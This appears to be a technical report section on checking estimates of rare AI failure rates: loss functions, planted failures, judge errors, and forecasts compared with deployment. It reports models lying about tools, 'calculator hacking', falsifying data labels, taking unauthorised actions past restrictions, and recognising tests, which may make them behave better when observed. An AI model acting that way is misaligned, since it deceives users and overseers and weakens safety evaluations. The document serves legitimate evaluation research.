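A very large plain Monte Carlo run provides a reference value for the real policy, but that value has its own sampling error. If a million rollouts produce five failures, the exact 95% interval for the expected number is about 1.6 to 11.7. An estimate of five failures per million would match this run exactly, but it could still be about three times the true rate or less than half of it.

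| Failures in the reference run | True rate divided by measured rate (95% interval) | Rollouts needed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 to 2.33 | 5 million |
| 20 | 0.61 to 1.54 | 20 million |
| 50 | 0.74 to 1.32 | 50 million |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 400 million |

If an estimator has a relative error of a and the reference run contains k failures, the difference between their two failure-rate estimates has a relative error of about √(a² + 1/k). For an estimator with a 10% error and a reference run with five failures, that is 46%, and nearly all of it comes from the reference run.

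Small failure counts are more useful when a tester adds them up across policies. Suppose an estimator gives a failure rate of one in 100,000 for each of 50 policies, and the tester runs each policy 20,000 times. The expected total is ten failures. If 30 occur, the estimates are too low by a factor of between 2 and 4.3 on average, though the total doesn't show which ones are wrong.

Even when there are too few plain rollouts to confirm an estimated failure rate, they can show that it is too low, which is usually the more dangerous error. If the estimate is one in a million, 100,000 rollouts should produce 0.1 failures on average, and the chance of three or more is about one in 6,500, so seeing three would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. The same test can't show that the estimate is too high, because 100,000 rollouts without a failure are likely whether the true rate is one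 in a million or one in a billion.

### How to score an estimate

Researchers who have reference values for many different failures use a loss function to turn the errors into one number, where lower is better. If q is the reference value and p the estimate, three common choices are

squared error = (p − q)²

log error = (ln p − ln q)²

Itakura-Saito loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed a fourth, the shifted-power loss:

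q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates compared with overestimates. The penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and underestimates receive the larger penalty above that. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura-Saito loss.

The table gives each loss for a true rate of one in 100,000, with the squared error divided by q². The last column uses α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², one of the settings in their experiments.

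| Estimate | Squared error | Log error | Itakura-Saito | Shifted-power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 21.2 | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | About 3,400 |

Squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero when the true failure rate is tiny. When squared errors are averaged over several failure rates, the most common failures dominate. A 10% error on a rate of one in 100,000 adds a million times as much to the average as estimating zero for a rate of one in a billion.

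Log error and the Itakura-Saito loss measure relative errors, but a single estimate of zero makes the average infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates before scoring them. The shifted-power loss needs no such adjustment, but the loss it assigns to a zero depends on ε. At the setting in the table, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,400 when the true rate is one in 100,000, but only about 30 when it is one in a billion. The smaller loss is roughly what an estimate 290 times too high would receive. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons held, but the losses of methods that often return zero changed steeply.

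Another flaw of log error is that minimizing it can underestimate the expected rate when the true rate is uncertain. Suppose the evidence makes one in 10,000 and one in a million equally plausible. The expected rate is about one in 20,000, but reporting one in 100,000 gives the lowest expected log error. The expected Itakura-Saito loss is lowest when the report equals the expected rate. The same would be true of the shifted-power loss without the factor q^(α−2), which puts common and rare failures on the same scale. With that factor and α = 1.5, the best report in this example is one in 100,000, as with log error.

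The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method H's estimates are always ten times too high, while method M's are exactly right for nine failures out of ten and 100 times too low for the tenth.

| Loss | H | M |
|---|---|---|
| Log error | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Itakura-Saito | 1.4 | 9.4 |

The ranking of the activation methods reverses in the same way. Splitting in activation space has the lower log error, but with α = 2 its average loss on the one-layer model was 670, compared with 7.9 for quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate.

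A heavy penalty for underestimates suits a decision about whether to release a dangerous system, but a method can improve its score under that penalty just by adding a safety margin. Multiplying all of M's estimates by ten would cut its Itakura-Saito loss from 9.4 to 1.9, close to H's, without adding any information about which failures are likely.

### Tested on common failures, used on rare ones

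Researchers build these estimators for failures too rare to count directly, so they can compare the estimates with direct counts only where failures are more common. ALE's estimates, for instance, agree with direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000, but that is weak evidence of accuracy at one in ten million.

Parulekar and Liu give unusually direct evidence that this matters. They grouped the target tokens by how often each appeared in the reference run of 4.3 billion samples. The table shows the losses on the two-layer model with α = 1.5.

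| Appearances | Approximate rate per billion | Quadratic logit decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 | 1–5 | 108 | 18 |
| 20–49 | 5–12 | 76 | 17 |
| 50–199 | 12–47 | 51 | 21 |
| 200–1,999 | 47–470 | 36 | 28 |
| 2,000 or more | Over 470 | 15 | 89 |

A researcher with only ten million reference samples could have checked little beyond the last row, and would have chosen the method that did worse on all the rarer tokens. The ranking of the methods also reversed between common and rare tokens on the four-layer model, but not on the one-layer model. Noise in the reference values is unlikely to explain the reversal, because splitting also did better on tokens with 50 to 199 appearances, whose reference values have a relative error of 14% or less.

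Testers can check whether an estimator's errors grow as failures get rarer. If its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.2 at one in 1,000, 1.5 at one in 10,000 and 2 at one in 100,000, testers have no good reason to expect the error to stay at a factor of 2 at one in ten million. They can test the method at that rarity on problems with known answers, but this doesn't show how it behaves on the real policy.

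### Failures planted on purpose

Another way to test an estimator, however rare the failure, is to add a failure of known probability to the real policy. For example, a tester could modify a robot's controller so that the robot drops its load whenever the lighting and the object's position both fall within narrow ranges, which happens once in 100,000 rollouts. A colleague who doesn't know about the change then estimates the failure rates of both versions. The two estimates should differ by about one in 100,000.

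Deliberately planting failures in the real system tests the whole procedure, including the search and the judge. Finding one planted failure is weak evidence, so the tester needs to plant many. If the procedure finds 18 out of 20, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%. That rate applies only to the kinds of failure that people think of planting, which may be easier to find than the ones they overlook.

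Past failures can serve the same purpose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined a fault introduced with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Their automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault.

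They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with a later model, GPT-5.4, and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They therefore concluded with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a given kind would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten kinds raises the chance of missing one to 5%. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. Planting faults at that frequency would test this assumption.

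### Agreement between methods

When two methods with different assumptions give very different estimates, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because both methods may make the same mistake. If each has a one in five chance of missing the main kind of failure, and those chances are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If both rely on the same initial search, both could miss it as often as one time in five.

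Repeating a single method with new random numbers is an even weaker check. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method and quadratic logit decomposition five times on each of 264 tasks. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error in any setting, because each method made almost the same error on a given token every time. The spread between runs would therefore have made the estimates look far more accurate than they were.

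Bai and colleagues argue that importance sampling often needs to cover only the most likely failures, but they still consider it safer to cover every important region when testers can find them all. Samplers that miss the same regions will agree with one another, so comparing methods that fail for different reasons is more informative. For example, testers can compare importance sampling, which depends on its proposal distribution, with splitting, which depends on its score.

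### What the judge gets wrong

Even a perfect estimator measures how often the judge flags a rollout, which may differ from how often the policy fails. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge flags and f the share of harmless rollouts that it flags,

measured rate = sp + f(1 − p)

If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless rollouts, a million rollouts produce about 110 flags. About 100 of those are false, so the measured rate is about eleven times the true one.

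Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help much unless the tester knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If 100 of 110 flags are expected to be false, but that rate is known only to within 20%, there could be anywhere from 80 to 120 false flags, leaving between 30 real failures and an impossible minus ten. Having people review all 110 flags is better, because every flag from real traffic could be a false alarm. OpenAI says this has been the case for the most serious misbehaviour grade in its monitoring, where the only correct flags came from artificial tests of the monitor.

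Reviewing flagged rollouts can't reveal failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only seven of the ten real failures, the reviewed estimate is 30% too low. Randomly checking unflagged rollouts is inefficient. If a reviewer checks 1,000 and finds no failures, there could still be up to 3,000 missed failures in a million rollouts by the rule of three, which is 300 times the true number.

A second judge can help estimate the total number of failures, including those neither judge found. If judge A finds eight real failures and judge B finds seven, including five of A's eight, then B caught 63% of the failures A found. If B caught the same share of all failures, its seven suggest a total of about eleven. This works only if the judges miss failures independently. Two similar language models probably miss many of the same subtle failures, which would make the estimate too low.

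With importance sampling, a single judging error can badly distort the estimate. In the earlier example of a language model that complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, the altered model complies half the time. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.002, while each refusal has a weight of about 2. One wrongly flagged refusal among 1,000 answers therefore adds 0.2 percentage points to an estimate that should be about 0.1%. Reviewers should start with the flags that have the largest weights. Extrapolation is less sensitive to false alarms because it measures the failure rate where failures are common, for example at around 10%.

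### Comparing forecasts with deployment

Only deployment tests an estimate under real conditions. Williams and colleagues compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with rates measured after release for successive versions of GPT-5. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

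The table shows three good and three poor forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

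Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a log scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate strongly, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

The simulation was better at predicting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content, such as hate or violence, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts predicted 7. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

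The comparison with unchanged rates scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

where K is the number of flagged replies out of N and p is the forecast. This score uses the observed count directly, so it doesn't treat the observed rate as exact. A forecast of zero would get an infinite score if a single reply were flagged, so the researchers used (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N to calculate forecasts from simulated counts. The score still gives more weight to common faults. Forecasting fabricated facts 2.5 times too low cost about 1.4 times as much as forecasting calculator hacking 21 times too low, so it is a poor way to choose a method for rare catastrophes.

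The researchers fixed these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They later found that they had entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. They disclosed that correcting their errors removed the simulation's apparent advantage over assuming no change. This shows how much one common category can affect an average.

A forecast can match the failure rate observed in deployment even if the grader that identifies failures is inaccurate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader also wrongly flags 10 in 100,000, both before and after release. The forecast and the observed rate will then both be about 11 in 100,000.

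An unbiased estimator can also look too optimistic when a developer uses its estimates to choose which model to release. Suppose five versions have the same true failure rate, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will usually be less than half the true rate, so if the developer releases that version, users will usually see more than twice as many failures as predicted.

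These comparisons also leave the rarest failures unchecked. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. In its summary of the method, OpenAI therefore recommends traditional, targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on these conversations as in real use. Across the three models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

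### Simulator errors and changing inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the test set-up differs from the real system or because users send different inputs after release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the test set-up on conversations from its own deployment. Because these inputs matched the real ones, any difference between its test replies and its real replies came mainly from the set-up. They measured the effect of changed inputs by using conversations from the previous deployment instead.

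Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Chance can't explain the calculator hacking error. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, as the study's sample sizes suggest, it was based on about three flagged conversations. The exact confidence interval would then be 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below the observed rate of 35. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in how the test generated replies, which they have since fixed.

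Testers can make the same comparison with robots by replaying recorded real conditions in the simulator. Without real data, they can at least compare simulators. DNV describes tests of a drone and a car's cruise control. In these tests, researchers calculated a safe range of conditions from a simple model, then looked for failures in a more realistic one. A disagreement reveals a problem with the simple model, but agreement doesn't show that the realistic one is accurate.

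Old inputs and existing tests are especially poor guides when a new policy can do new things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods without supervision. During limited internal use, the model took unauthorised actions of kinds that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI says earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept trying. The company paused access and used the incidents to design new tests.

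### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements. GPT-5.2 classified conversations replayed from real use as tests at close to the same rate as real conversations.

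A model's ability to recognise tests could make a failure estimate much too low. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails at the rate it would in real use. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the true rate is the measured rate divided by 1 − *a*. In one Apollo Research test reported by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Astra recognised 41% of the tests, as its written reasoning suggested at one setting, the corrected rate would be 0.29%. If it recognised 99% of them but its written reasoning usually didn't show this, the corrected rate would be 17%.

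Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, or whether Astra behaves better when it recognises a test. The exact confidence interval for 17 failures in 10,000 runs is 0.10% to 0.27%, but it accounts only for sampling error. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval without showing how Astra behaves in real use.

Replaying real tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may reflect how Astra differs from the others. OpenAI prefers a blind comparison in which another model sees a real and a simulated record of the same task and tries to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it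 couldn't tell them apart.
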